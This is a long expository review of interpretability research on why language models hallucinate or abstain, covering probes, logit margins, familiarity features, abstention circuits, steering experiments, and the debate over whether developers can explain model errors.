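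The probe can rank an answer first and still rate it more likely wrong than right. In the Volvo example, it gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5% chance of being right. The added answers also came from a database while the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe might have responded partly to a difference other than correctness.

Selecting the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one. This method therefore cannot achieve most of the possible gain, because the probe can only select an answer that the model has produced.

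### How a decodable answer loses at the output

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined how a model can select a wrong answer when its activations point to the right one. They looked at the first token of the answer and defined the selection margin as

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of the right token and $z_b$ is the highest logit of any other token that contains a letter or digit. If the margin is negative, the model begins a different answer.

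Suppose someone was born in Hull but a model outputs "Leeds". A vector in the middle layers may favour "Hull" over a handful of other cities, but "Hull" must have the highest score in the whole vocabulary after the last layer to be selected. It may not, either because the later layers add more support for "Leeds" or because the support for "Hull" was never strong enough.

The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, and the models answered only 14% to 28% correctly. For each failure, the researchers used three methods of reading the activations to check whether the right token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight other answers of the same kind.

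| Method | Failures in which the right token was decodable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Logit lens with a trained correction | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three agree | 10–16% |
| Control probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

The right token could therefore be decoded in a substantial minority of the failures, more often than expected from the control. But different methods often picked out different failures. In most failures, any single method showed no sign that the model favoured the right answer.

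The model's final vector, averaged over all the questions, tended to favour tokens that are common in text. In 67% to 82% of failures, this average vector already favoured the wrong token that the model selected. Removing the direction linked to frequency recovered the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. Frequency therefore contributes to the errors but explains few of them on its own.

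### What the interventions restored

The main intervention moved the final vector towards the right token until that token's support reached the median level for questions the model had answered correctly. This made the right token win in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of equal size did so in at most 0.6% of failures, and adjusting only the support for the competing token did so in 2.6% to 7.6%.

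The edit also moves the competitor, because the directions of two tokens usually overlap. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output vectors for the two tokens and $u_a$ is $w_a$ scaled to length 1, the competitor's remaining lead is

$$e = z_b + (T - \pi)\,(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\,\lVert w_a \rVert$$

where $\pi$ is the support for the right token before the edit and $T$ is the target. Suppose that both output vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.3, and that "Hull" scores 14, "Leeds" scores 16 and the target is 18. The edit raises "Hull" to 18 and "Leeds" to 17.2, so "Hull" wins. If "Leeds" had started at 17, it would have reached 18.2 and still won. The lead was positive in 7% to 16% of failures, and none of those recovered.

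The high success rate does not show that the models had stored the answers, because the researchers had to supply the right token, and the edit would promote it even if the model had no information about the person. The researchers also paired each failure that had a decodable answer with another failure that had a similar margin, and the decodable ones recovered less often in all eight models. Ruscio and Thompson treat these comparisons as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some of the records.

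When the researchers made the edit at the first token and let the model finish on its own, the full answer was right in only 31% to 38% of failures. If the answer is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", for example, a model forced to start with "Mary" may name a different Mary. Even this rate probably overstates what the models had stored, because the edit supplies the whole answer when it is a single token.

Changing the prompt format gave better evidence that some of the facts were in the parameters. For 18 to 45 cases per model, the researchers found one format that gave the right answer and another that failed. For example, one format used "Question" and "Answer" and the other used "Q" and "A". The researchers copied the residual stream three quarters of the way through the network from the successful run into the failing one. The right token then scored highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with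 0% to 12% when the copied vector came from a different question. Copying only the outputs of the late MLP layers worked in 50% to 90% of cases, while copying those of the late attention layers had less consistent effects.

In these cases, the model itself had produced the answer to the same question, so success and failure already differed before the last quarter of the network. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that rewording a question had no significant effect on overall performance, because a change of format can help with some facts and hurt with others without changing the average.

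These figures come from a revised version of the study. The software in an earlier version applied the final normalisation step twice, which distorted the vectors used for every measurement at the output. Depending on the model, the distorted vectors reproduced the model's own top token 16% to 88% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The earlier version reported that raising support for the right token almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. In the revised version, it worked in 90.7% of failures, although the prompts had also changed. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models fall into two types, one limited by weak support for the answer and the other by strong competitors.

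### Why written reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can help a model answer a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", even though it has no intermediate steps to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 100 tries, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

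One reason is extra computation, since every token the model writes takes another pass through all its layers and later tokens can use the results. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions. The last two rows come from a separate calculation.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
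|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that states facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On a single try, the filler text provided most of the benefit. Writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

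The content of the reasoning also matters, especially over many tries. Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. Gemini still answered correctly, an effect they call factual priming, but it failed when given meaningless text of similar length. Lists of facts also helped more than meaningless text across both question sets.

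False facts can have the opposite effect. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. This is partly because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not otherwise recall, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. These models also answered correctly more consistently over eight attempts, so the improvement did not come just from more varied guesses. Gemma 3, which was only prompted to think step by step, became less consistent.

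Even models trained to reason may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that four reasoning models reasoned better about factual questions when the prompt told them to think step by step. Training with rewards for right answers improved their recall.

Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, but this does not show that GPT-5 had stored the facts in the reverse direction. Gekhman and colleagues found that models often list candidate answers while reasoning, which would let them check each one in the direction they know. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model might think of famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match. Neither study tested whether reasoning narrows the gap in this way.

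### Whether a decodable fact is known

*Inside-Out* counts Gemma 2 as fully knowing who makes the Volvo B58, because the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Calderon and colleagues would say it does not know, because it answers "BMW". They would call this a recall failure only if the model could complete the fact in its original context. Ruscio and Thompson avoid the word "know" because reasonable tests disagree about which facts a model has available. They say only that a given method can decode the right token, and warn against treating this as a belief.

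Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be a fact that the model can recall in a different context. The passage about the Volvo B58 would be a good test of this. If Gemma 2 completed it with "Volvo Buses", the fact would be in its parameters, and a better prompt or some reasoning might be enough for the model to recall it.

If the model still wrote "BMW", the probe might have detected something weaker than the fact. As *Inside-Out* points out, a model can represent that an answer is wrong without having the right one. Gemma 2 might have some evidence against BMW but too little information to produce the name of the bus maker. In that case, more reasoning would probably not help, and the model would need to learn the fact from more training text.

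## How a model comes to answer instead of saying it does not know

Gemma 2 named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, but it could have said that it did not know. A trained model declines some questions and makes up answers to others, so something in its computation must differ between the two cases. Scoring that rewards guessing does not explain why the model declines one question and not another.

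### Familiar and unfamiliar names

One difference appears at the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of the facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they then split the vector at the last token of each name into features and gave every feature a score:

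$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of unknown or known names on which the feature is active. A feature that was active on every unknown name and no known one would score 1. Reversing the subtraction finds features for known names. To avoid picking a feature that works only for songs, for example, they calculated the score separately for each of the four types and chose the feature with the highest minimum score.

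The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers added a feature's direction to the model's vectors while it processed a question, a technique called steering. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the direction for unknown names made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. In another test, it made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write to this direction, the model abstained much less often. Adding the direction for known names reduced abstention only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss.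 The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained on when to abstain. Post-training therefore seems to have linked abstention to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

The features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" weakened this attention even for known names, and steering towards "known" strengthened it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to abstain and leave it with fewer facts to answer from.

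These experiments show what effects the directions can have, but not how large those effects are in normal operation, because the added vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector at that point. The signal also has little influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge. When Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favoured "yes", and steering changed this only slightly.

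### Abstention by default

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. They approximated its MLP layers with a network of more interpretable features, then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on a single prompt.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no such sports figure. A group of features that lead to such an apology was active. The features that activated this group respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the apology further. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the apology, and the model answered "Basketball".

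The default seems to come from post-training. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the features for known names made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced a word that suggested doubt. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

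The account also explains how a familiar name can lead to a false answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It said it could not name a paper by a less well-known researcher. Several of the features for known names were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan, and the model eventually abstained when the researchers weakened them substantially. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model had no correct title to give.

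This is one of the few mechanistic explanations of a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. It covers one example, and the researchers did not measure how many other hallucinations share its cause.

Strengthening the signal for known names readily stopped Claude from abstaining but had little effect in Gemma 2. The two studies used different models and different methods, and either could explain the different results.

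### Familiarity in models that never abstain

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether familiarity is a matter of degree, using 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. For each of 12 chat models, Brzezinka trained a probe on the vector at the last token of a question such as "Who is X?", taken before the model began its answer.

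In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe scored a real name above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. A classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 79%, so spelling could explain part of this result but not all of it. In Bielik and PLLuM, which were adapted to Polish, the score also rose with the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 across models. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. The extra training on Polish text probably made the difference, since two of the PLLuM models had higher correlations than the models they were built from (0.28 against 0.10, and 0.36 against 0.19).

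In Gemma 4 12B, steering the model's vectors towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering them towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of these athletes instead. Steering them by the same amount in random directions never made the model abstain and often turned its output into nonsense.

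The test had only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka calculated the steering direction from those same athletes. The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer. So the result does not establish that the model's own familiarity signal, computed while it reads the question, determines whether it abstains.

The other three models in this part of the study each gave 1,600 answers without abstaining, even about invented people, although the probe could detect familiarity in their activations. Gemma 4 abstained on 52% to 64% of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but on only 3% of answers about cities. A familiarity signal therefore leads to abstention only if post-training connects the two, which it may do for some subjects and not others.

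Gemma 4 also had a direction for abstention in a later layer, almost unrelated to the one for familiarity. Steering against it cut abstention on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Steering towards it had no effect on well-known athletes.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Familiarity cannot explain every case in which a model answers. A question about an unsolved problem may contain no unfamiliar names, and a question about a passage may be unanswerable because the passage leaves out the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions by comparing logits at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

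They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The margin is

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit of any answering token and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ the highest of any abstaining one. Unlike the selection margin between right and wrong answers, it does not depend on whether the answer is correct. On one question with no known answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. This means that the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$), and the model did answer.

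The researchers tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from three datasets. About half of the questions were unanswerable. KUQ includes questions about things nobody knows, such as future events. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which may be missing. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote.

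On average, an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. The margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The models also abstained on 32% of the answerable questions in the test set.

### Finding the components

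Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin can be divided among the components that contribute to it:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Attention head or MLP layer $k$ adds $v_k$, and $\kappa$ covers the few remaining terms. A positive $v_k$ favours answering, and a negative one favours abstaining.

To find the components that affect whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model. They gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice from the same point, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. They classified a component as answer-favouring if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-favouring if its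 gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They left out components whose gates followed the pressure both times.

The remaining components are called the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%), and about a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP layers.

Answer-favouring components tended to come earlier than abstention-favouring ones, outnumbering them by an average of 1.8 to 1 in the first 80% of the layers. The running total of contributions rose until about that depth, whether the model went on to answer an unanswerable question or to abstain correctly. When it abstained, the total then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for an answer builds up first, and that the later push towards abstention is often too weak to reverse it. The order is less clear in Gemma 3 4B, where the average depths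 of the two kinds of component differed by only 2% of the network.

### What removing the components did

If the classification is right, removing a model's answer-favouring components should make it abstain more often. The researchers removed each kind of component in turn and counted how many of the 1,500 test questions led the model to switch between answering and abstaining. The table gives averages over the ten models.

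| Components removed | Abstention became an answer | Answer became an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-favouring | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer-favouring | 31.7% | 3.4% |

Removing the answer-favouring components made the models answer more often. Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on about 63% of the questions, and 60.0% of all questions changed from abstentions to answers, so it answered nearly everything. Only Gemma 3 4B changed mostly in the expected direction, from answers to abstentions, while Qwen 3.5 9B changed about equally in both directions. The figure for Llama 3.2 3B cannot be right, because 59.7% of the questions supposedly changed from abstentions to answers when the model had abstained on only about 54%.

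Nguyen and colleagues propose that the answer-favouring components separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing these components reduced the chance that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when random components were removed and 3 when abstention-favouring ones were. In Qwen 3.5 4B, removing the answer-favouring components reduced it from 73% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

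The method of classification shows how this could happen. It depends on the difference between a component's contributions to the two kinds of question, not on whether those contributions are positive. Suppose a component adds −0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method would classify it as answer-favouring, because its contribution is higher on answerable questions, although it always pushes towards abstention. If an unanswerable question has a margin of −1.0, removing this component changes the margin to +0.5, and the model answers. (Nguyen and colleagues give the reverse example, in which a component that adds +0.3 and +1.5 counts as abstention-favouring.)

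This explanation fits both the direction of the changes and the loss of separation. It weakens the claim about order, because an early "answer-favouring" component may not support answering. The running totals are better evidence about order, since they use the contributions themselves.

Strengthening the components gave results closer to what their names suggest. Tripling the output of answer-favouring components reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions, but raised unsupported answers from 29.6% to 41.8% of unanswerable ones. Tripling the output of abstention-favouring components had the opposite effects. Strengthening and removing the answer-favouring components therefore both made models answer more, which could not happen if each component added a fixed amount to the margin. Later layers probably respond to the change as well.

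Damage to the model could also explain part of the pattern. Any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, so a model that had begun to write nonsense would be counted as answering. Removing either kind of component led to more answers, which is also what damage would do. The researchers report how removing random components affected the separation between the two kinds of question, but not how often it turned abstentions into answers.

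The same problem affects their most extreme test, which multiplied a component's output by up to 1,000. At that strength, later layers receive little except that component's direction. Amplifying an answer-favouring component almost eliminated needless abstentions. Amplifying an abstention-favouring one left unsupported answers at 26%, which the researchers took as a sign that these components are weak. But in seven of the ten models, the share of unsupported answers stayed within half a percentage point of its starting value, as would happen if the models produced nonsense that was counted as an answer.

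Researchers could check for damage by reading what the models write after each intervention. They could also remove only the answer-favouring components that raise the margin on both kinds of question. If the proposed account is right, the models should then abstain more often.

### Two answers in detail

The two examples that Nguyen and colleagues analyse in detail are less clear-cut than the averages suggest. In the first, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model said yes, and one MLP layer contributed +8.27 to the total margin of +7.94. KUQ labels the question unanswerable because it concerns an open research problem, but a cautious yes would be reasonable.

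In the second example, Ministral 3B read a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. When asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", the model wrote that Labour's key figures did not return. The researchers count this as a failure to abstain, although the passage supports the response and the response corrects the question's false assumption.

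The circuit also did not produce that response. Its largest contributions added up to −5.22, in favour of abstaining, while the full margin was +1.37, so everything else in the model must have added about 6.6. This example is not typical, since the circuit's total had the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of the test questions.

### Using the circuit to decide

The circuit helps predict when a model should abstain, even if its workings remain unclear. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. Using its predictions instead of the sign of the margin raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached 69.4%.

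Most of the gain came from a drop in needless abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The reported accuracy implies that unsupported answers fell much less, from 29.6% to about 25% of unanswerable questions. The method therefore reduces hallucination less than the overall gain suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. If a model names the wrong son for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, its statement is false, but the study would count a margin in favour of answering as the correct decision. The same applies to the paper that Claude wrongly attributed to Karpathy, since he has written papers it could have named. The circuit may contribute to such errors, but this study does not test that.

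### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons, which are smaller units than attention heads and MLP layers. They found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict reliably when it would hallucinate. Changing the activity of these neurons affected over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a prompt when the model should not. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, so they probably emerge during pretraining, like the features for familiar names.

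*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested these claims. Small sets of neurons again predicted hallucination well, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the results did not support the idea that only these neurons are responsible. The method trains a probe with a penalty that makes it use as few neurons as possible, so if ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, the probe may keep only one. The chosen neurons also differed partly between subject areas, and none was chosen for all three question sets.

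The neurons are therefore better seen as a sample from a larger group. They can serve as a warning sign for hallucination, but identifying them does not locate its cause.

### Creativity and wrong answers

The same model components might support both fiction and false answers, since both involve making things up. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value while the models wrote short stories, then scored the stories for creativity. One measure was how much the meaning changed from each sentence to the next.

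They then took the ten components whose loss reduced creativity most and repeated the replacement on two sets of factual questions. Replacing some of these components improved the models' accuracy, and clearly more than replacing randomly chosen ones did. The researchers report only the components that passed this comparison, so the link does not hold for everything that supports creative writing.

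They also compared two directions in the models' activations, one from plain stories to creative ones and the other from right answers to wrong ones on 500 trivia questions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Steering towards creativity made stories more surprising and answers less accurate, and steering away from it did the reverse.

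As a control, the researchers compared the creativity direction with a direction for film-review sentiment. The similarity was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. The Qwen figure suggests that directions calculated from average activations can overlap for reasons unrelated to hallucination. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show an effect on the answers.

In this study, hallucination means a wrong short answer to an answerable question, the kind of error that Nguyen and colleagues exclude. Accuracy rises when the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, not when it abstains. The shared components may therefore affect which answer a model gives more than whether it gives one.

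### One mechanism or several

The evidence suggests that several mechanisms affect whether a model answers or abstains. In Gemma 4, the directions for familiarity and abstention were nearly unrelated and lay at different depths. Other models had the familiarity signal but never abstained. Detecting that a passage lacks the answer also requires different information from recognising a name, since a passage about someone famous may still lack the answer.

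Ferrando and colleagues found another signal in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a feature at the last token before the answer. It is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. When the model did answer a question, the feature separated wrong answers from right ones about 73% of the time. It seems to reflect doubt about the particular question, whereas the features for names reflect whether the subject is familiar. In the Karpathy example, the name was familiar, so a model would have needed doubt about the question itself to abstain.

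Separate studies cannot rule out that these mechanisms share components. Llama 3.1 8B would suit a direct comparison because the work on names, the Commit-Abstain Circuit and creativity all includes it. Researchers could check whether the components linked to creativity belong to the circuit, and whether steering towards an unfamiliar name changes the circuit's contributions. If steering changed them only for questions about people and places, the familiarity signal would be one of several inputs to a shared decision. If steering had no effect on the circuit, the two studies would have found separate mechanisms for abstention.

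### Whether probes work on new kinds of question

If all these errors shared one internal signal, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Brzezinka trained probes to separate known names from invented ones, using questions in Polish or English, and tested them in the other language. When the names stayed the same, the probes kept at least 96% of their accuracy. When the names were also new, they kept 98% to 100% on the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% on the Gemma 4 models.

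Predicting wrong answers is harder than recognising invented names. For real names, the probe scored wrongly answered questions as less familiar than correctly answered ones 76% of the time in Bielik and 72% in PLLuM. The figure was 91% in Qwen3, but it is based on only seven names that the model usually got right. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree, was higher for wrongly answered questions than for correctly answered ones 76% to 81% of the time across the four models tested.

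Nguyen and colleagues tested their trained network on two new sets of questions without retraining it. In every model, its decisions were better than those based on the sign of the margin, by about 5 percentage points on HotpotQA and 9 on SelfAware. But both sets resemble ones it was trained on. In HotpotQA, misleading documents replace ones needed for the answer, much as a needed document is removed in MuSiQue. SelfAware, like KUQ, contains questions with no definite answer.

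A harder test would use answerable questions that the model gets wrong. For example, researchers could train a probe on questions with missing documents, then apply it to reverse questions about facts the model can recall in the other direction. These questions contain familiar names and have correct answers, so the probe couldn't detect the error from an unfamiliar name or a missing document.

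## Can developers explain these errors?

Anthropic's researchers could explain why Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, but they needed a second, specially built network to trace that one error. Researchers study few errors this closely. Critics often complain that developers do not understand their own language models.

The strongest defensible version of the complaint is that when a deployed model makes a particular error, its developers cannot say which parameters produced it or predict the next error. Its premises are that nobody designed the computation that went wrong, that current tools cannot recover it afterwards, and that developers who don't know the mechanism can't foresee its errors.

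It is true that developers don't design the way a language model recalls facts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the contrasting example of a delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Nobody wrote the part of a language model that recalls birthdays. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". But this doesn't settle whether anyone can explain a model's errors, since cardiologists can explain many heart attacks even though nobody designed the heart.

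In most of the open models that researchers study, nearly every parameter takes part in every answer, so asking which parameters were involved in an error does little to narrow down the cause. It is more useful to ask whether some small group of parameters made the difference between the wrong answer and the right one.

### What developers admit

Amodei wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of them. It had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

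He was arguing for more work on interpretability, so he had a reason to stress how much was missing. But he also expected a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027, although detecting a problem is easier than explaining it.

Other developers have made similar admissions. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios adds that none of the AI companies dispute that they don't know exactly why or how their models work. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*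 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way for the field to provide the robust guarantees some people want.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against building superintelligent AI, set an even higher standard for understanding. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. They estimate that interpretability research has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

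Most of these admissions are about understanding a whole model, and explaining one error should require much less. A doctor can diagnose a broken arm without a complete theory of the body. The admissions therefore support the complaint, but they can't establish it without evidence from particular errors.

### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, took the opposite position in 2023. The firm claimed in a briefing to the US president, and later in evidence to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Martin Casado, one of its general partners, told a US Senate forum that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but did not name any of these advances (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

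Casado was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, on the grounds that thousands of people can check open code line by line for flaws. That is a good argument for ordinary software, but nobody can read the billions of parameters in an open language model this way. The short program that runs them contains none of the facts the model may get wrong.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim at once. Nanda responded that almost anyone working in machine learning should have known it was false. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the firm's statement, called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he "hadn't proofread" the statement. If Anyone Builds It found no evidence that the firm or any of the signatories went back to the two governments to correct the record.

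### A rise in hallucination without a known cause

In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, OpenAI also reported an unexplained increase in hallucination. The reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming those are shares of all questions.

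| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge. About o3, it wrote only that the model tends to make more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results".

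The observation about claims may explain more than OpenAI allowed. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the extra ones right, which is plausible for questions o1 was unsure about. Greater willingness to answer could then account for the whole increase in errors. It would also explain why the increase was small on SimpleQA, from 44% to 51%, since o1 already attempted 91% of those questions and left o3 little room to attempt more.

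Checking this would require the results for each question, which the card does not include. Even then, it would not explain why o3's training made it more willing to answer. Kalai and colleagues later argued that scoring rewards guessing, which would fit, but they did not test this on o3. OpenAI had the parameters, the training data and the earlier model, so lack of access was not the obstacle. The card was written for the launch, and OpenAI may have found the cause since then. It has also retired the model.

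For an article, Axios asked ChatGPT to explain why models are opaque. ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI had admitted "more research is needed" to understand why some versions of GPT-4 hallucinated more than earlier ones. OpenAI used those words about o3, so ChatGPT may have attached a real quotation to the wrong model. Axios reports that a person at OpenAI confirmed the explanation was accurate.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.9

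In 2024 people noticed that chatbots said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated the error in Llama 3.1 8B. Its researchers had already recorded which kinds of text activate each neuron most strongly, and trained another model to summarise the results in English. When Llama gave the wrong answer, they looked up the descriptions of the neurons that were most active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the strongest responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates in general or to Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, Llama answered correctly.

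Yudkowsky writes that he applauded the demonstration because he had never seen anyone find an influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. He points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

The method has worked on at least one other error. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a reader described asking Llama how many Rs are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Transluce's tool showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama answered two.

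These demonstrations address the first two of the four tests of a mechanistic explanation, since they locate a cause and intervene on it. But the accounts don't mention suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons, so it isn't clear that these particular neurons mattered. They also don't report what else changed. Suppressing the neurons for dates would presumably make the model worse at questions such as whether 9 September comes before 11 September.

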